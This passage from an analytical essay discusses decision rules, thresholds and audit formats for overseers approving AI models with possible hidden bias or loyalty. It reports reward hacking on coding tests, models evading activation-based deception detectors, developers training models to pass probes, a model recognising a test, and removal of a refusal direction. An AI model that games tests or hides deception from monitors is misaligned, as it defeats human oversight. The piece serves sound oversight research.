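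A more cautious overseer could let either kind of evidence block approval, a rule medical statisticians call "believe the positive". Only 40 biased models would get through, or 95 if the bias were well hidden, but the overseer would also block 2,280 unbiased models, compared with 475 if it relied on outputs. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* shows that the false-alarm rate under this rule can never exceed the sum of the two tests' rates. Here the rate is 24%, just under the limit of 25%.

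Compared with letting outputs decide, this rule blocks about 11 extra unbiased models for each extra biased one, or about five when the bias is well hidden. Blocking that many might be justified to keep a disloyal model out of safety work. It seems excessive for hiring, because an employer who can't use a blocked model may go back to a recruiter with worse biases. The vendor could also fairly complain that the overseer had blocked its model over a difference that never affected an applicant.

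Tripathy and Buckmann propose something close to this rule. Regulators could require vendors to show that adding demographic differences to a model's activations does not systematically alter its decisions. The proposal would need to limit the size of the added differences. Otherwise, a vendor could fail because the differences were unrealistically large, or pass because they damaged the model's answers, as seems to have happened with Llama-3.1.

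The overseer could instead decide by the type of claim, in line with Seth and Sankarapu's distinction between limits on demographic bias and the absence of a hidden objective. The hiring vendor could then claim that racial gaps in its tests were below a stated size, but not that race has no influence inside the model. A vendor suspected of building a hidden loyalty into its model could not claim that the model had none.

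This rule is good for keeping vendors honest, and honesty about limits helps legitimacy. But the rule guides what people may say about a model more than what to do with it. An overseer who accepts that nobody can rule out a hidden loyalty still has to approve or refuse the model. Vendors may also choose to make only claims that are easy to support.

The last option adapts the courts' fair-minded observer. The overseer would ask what that observer would conclude if she knew the internal findings and how often such findings are wrong. In *Gough*, it was unclear whether the observer should know what the juror had been thinking. With a model, she could have evidence about its internals without having to decide whether anyone was telling the truth.

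If she were told about the hiring model, she would learn that most models with these results are unbiased, and she would probably want another check before objecting. Courts put no number on a "real possibility" of bias, so it is hard to say whether 8% would be enough. When judging a suspected loyalty, she could also consider the circumstances, which the other three rules leave out. Suppose the vendor's stake in its training course raises her starting estimate from 5% to 20%. An internal warning would then raise it to 50%, even if clean outputs provided no reassurance.

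This rule seems the best of the four for legitimacy, because it gives people reasons for the decision without implying that the tests are infallible. Its effect on safety depends on whether people can use the information. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that an explanation of a model is valuable only if it improves somebody's decision. They cite an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions. This result is a reason not to assume that a better-informed observer will decide better, although the explanations studied were not audit reports with error rates.

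Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a report format that might help. It puts the developer's original claim beside the narrower claim that the evidence supports, and explains why they differ. For the hiring model, the original claim might be "This model does not discriminate by race." The narrower claim might be "Changing the name on 1,000 résumés changed no decisions for this job. The model's internal estimate of competence differed by race, and nobody yet knows whether this could affect decisions under other conditions."

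A model sometimes seemed to recognise the destructive-coding evaluation as a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore limit the safety claim to the test conditions, and suspend the claim about ordinary use until someone had repeated the test in a realistic setting.

### Enough to investigate, enough to block

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient for tuberculosis before they know whether the patient has it. The approach that de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review compares the harm of treating a healthy patient with the benefit of treating a sick one. An overseer can do the same. Let *C* be the cost of blocking an unbiased model and *M* the cost of approving a biased one. If no further test is possible, the overseer should block the model when the chance of bias exceeds

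*C* ÷ (*C* + *M*)

If approving a biased hiring model is four times as bad as blocking an unbiased one, the threshold for blocking is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The overseer would approve the model in the running example, because its probability of bias is 8%. If a disloyal model could do 99 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the threshold would be 1%, and even a weak internal warning would be enough to justify blocking it.

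Doctors seem to adjust their thresholds in this way. De Rooij and colleagues report a study in which doctors decided what to do about hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. Their choices implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for a stable patient in hospital and 3.4% for an unstable one. But doctors who named a threshold directly tended to choose one between 20% and 50%, whereas calculations from the harms gave about 2–3%. This may be because doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by doing nothing. Overseers may be similarly reluctant to act, especially since a company will complain if they block its model, while an applicant rejected by a biased model may never find out about the bias.

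Usually a further test is possible, and there are then two thresholds. Let *s* be the share of biased models that the follow-up would catch and *f* the share of unbiased models that it would wrongly flag. Investigation is worthwhile above

*fC* ÷ (*fC* + *sM*)

and the overseer should block the model without waiting above

(1 − *f*)*C* ÷ ((1 − *f*)*C* + (1 − *s*)*M*)

Suppose the follow-up catches 90% of biased models and wrongly flags 5% of unbiased ones, and *M* is again four times *C*. The thresholds are then about 1.4% and 70%. The overseer should approve a model that neither test flagged (0.6% chance of bias) and investigate one that only one test flagged (8% or 14%). A model that both tests flagged (72%) is just above the upper threshold. The overseer should reject it without a follow-up, because even a clean result would leave a 21% chance of bias, which is still too high to approve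 it.

In the running example, a bad follow-up result would raise the chance of bias from 8% to about 61%, and a clean one would lower it to about 0.9%. The next table compares this procedure with the simpler rules, assuming the follow-up's errors are also independent.

| Rule | Biased models approved (of 500) | Unbiased models blocked (of 9,500) | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs decide | 200 | 475 | 0 |
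| Either test can block | 40 | 2,280 | 0 |
| Block if both flag, investigate if one does | 62 | 204 | 2,405 |

Investigating disagreements produces fewer errors of both kinds than going by the outputs. But it requires 2,405 follow-ups, and the formulas don't include their cost. De Rooij and colleagues note that when a test is expensive or harmful, waiting may be better for patients barely above the lower threshold.

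A follow-up on the hiring model could change résumé details other than names and use more realistic instructions to see whether a gap appears. It could also check that the "competence" direction measures what the auditor thinks it does. Fuentes and Mueller built a second direction for hiring by comparing prompts whose résumés suited the job with prompts whose résumés did not. The general direction had given puzzling results in Llama-3 8B, but the new one clearly separated accepted from rejected applicants, and pushing activations backwards along it cut the hiring rate from 95.3% to 2.7%.

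A follow-up test for a hidden loyalty is likely to be much weaker. If it caught only 30% of loyal models and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a clean result would lower the estimated probability that a model is loyal only from 17% to 13%. The overseer might then approve the model for ordinary work but keep it away from tasks where a loyalty would be dangerous, such as evaluating its developer's next model.

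The order of the tests also matters. Inspecting the internals only when the outputs look bad takes less work, but Fanshawe and colleagues warn that the second test then can't catch cases the first one misses. In the invented example, when bias is well hidden, 475 of the 500 biased models would never get the internal inspection, which is the test most likely to catch them.

Gupta and colleagues also think that the evidence an overseer needs depends on its use. A pattern in a model's behaviour can justify monitoring or further investigation. Evidence that the behaviour has harmful effects in realistic conditions strengthens the case for restricting the model. They ask for causal evidence, which requires interventions and tests of other explanations, only for arguments that a system will stay safe when conditions change. They add that the right threshold depends on how harmful the two kinds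 of error are relative to each other.

Some people would object that waiting for good evidence is dangerous, and that demands for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues agree that weak evidence can justify action, but not that anyone should describe it as strong. An overseer can refuse to approve a model because there is a 25% chance that it is biased, but it would be wrong to announce that the model is biased when there is a 75% chance that it isn't. English courts also distinguish between a real possibility of bias and a finding of bias.

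An overseer should base a verdict of bias on a repeated difference in the model's realistic decisions, and should also require an intervention before naming an internal cause. Gupta and colleagues cite research on why chatbots refuse harmful requests as an example of good causal evidence. Researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed responsible, and when they removed it, the models stopped refusing but kept their general abilities. The uneven competence estimate in the running example is much weaker evidence, but it is a good reason to look further.

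### Training a model to pass

If an internal test can block approval, developers have a reason to train their models to pass it, and that training might only hide the bias. If the training cut the share of biased models that the test catches from 80% to 20%, the same as its false-alarm rate, passing the test would no longer be evidence that a model is unbiased. A model that passed both tests would then have a 2.2% chance of being biased, rather than 0.6%.

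*The Obfuscation Atlas* tested models on a coding task in which they could cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs. The researchers penalised models when a detector found signs of deception in their activations. Some models became honest. Others kept cheating, either with activations that no longer triggered the detector or with output that evaded it, typically by including a justification for the cheat. Even without the penalty, activations sometimes changed so much during training that the detector missed the deception, so an old detector can stop working when nobody has tried to defeat it. A strong penalty, combined with enough pressure to keep the model close to its original behaviour, reliably produced honest models. Training against a detector can therefore work, but the overseer needs a different test to find out whether it did.

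Seth and Sankarapu recognise that a developer could train a model to produce a pattern that a probe can easily detect but that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. This is one reason their proposed trial requires several kinds of evidence. The developer and verifier could not lower the trial's minimum scores, even by agreement. For probes, the minimum would be 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

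Keeping probes and test cases secret also helps, because a developer can train against them if the auditor publishes them all. But secrecy conflicts with telling the observer as much as possible, and if the auditor publishes nothing, the public has to take the result on trust. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest holding back some components and changing the methods over time. An auditor could publish the error rates and the general method immediately, and release the test cases once they are no longer in use.
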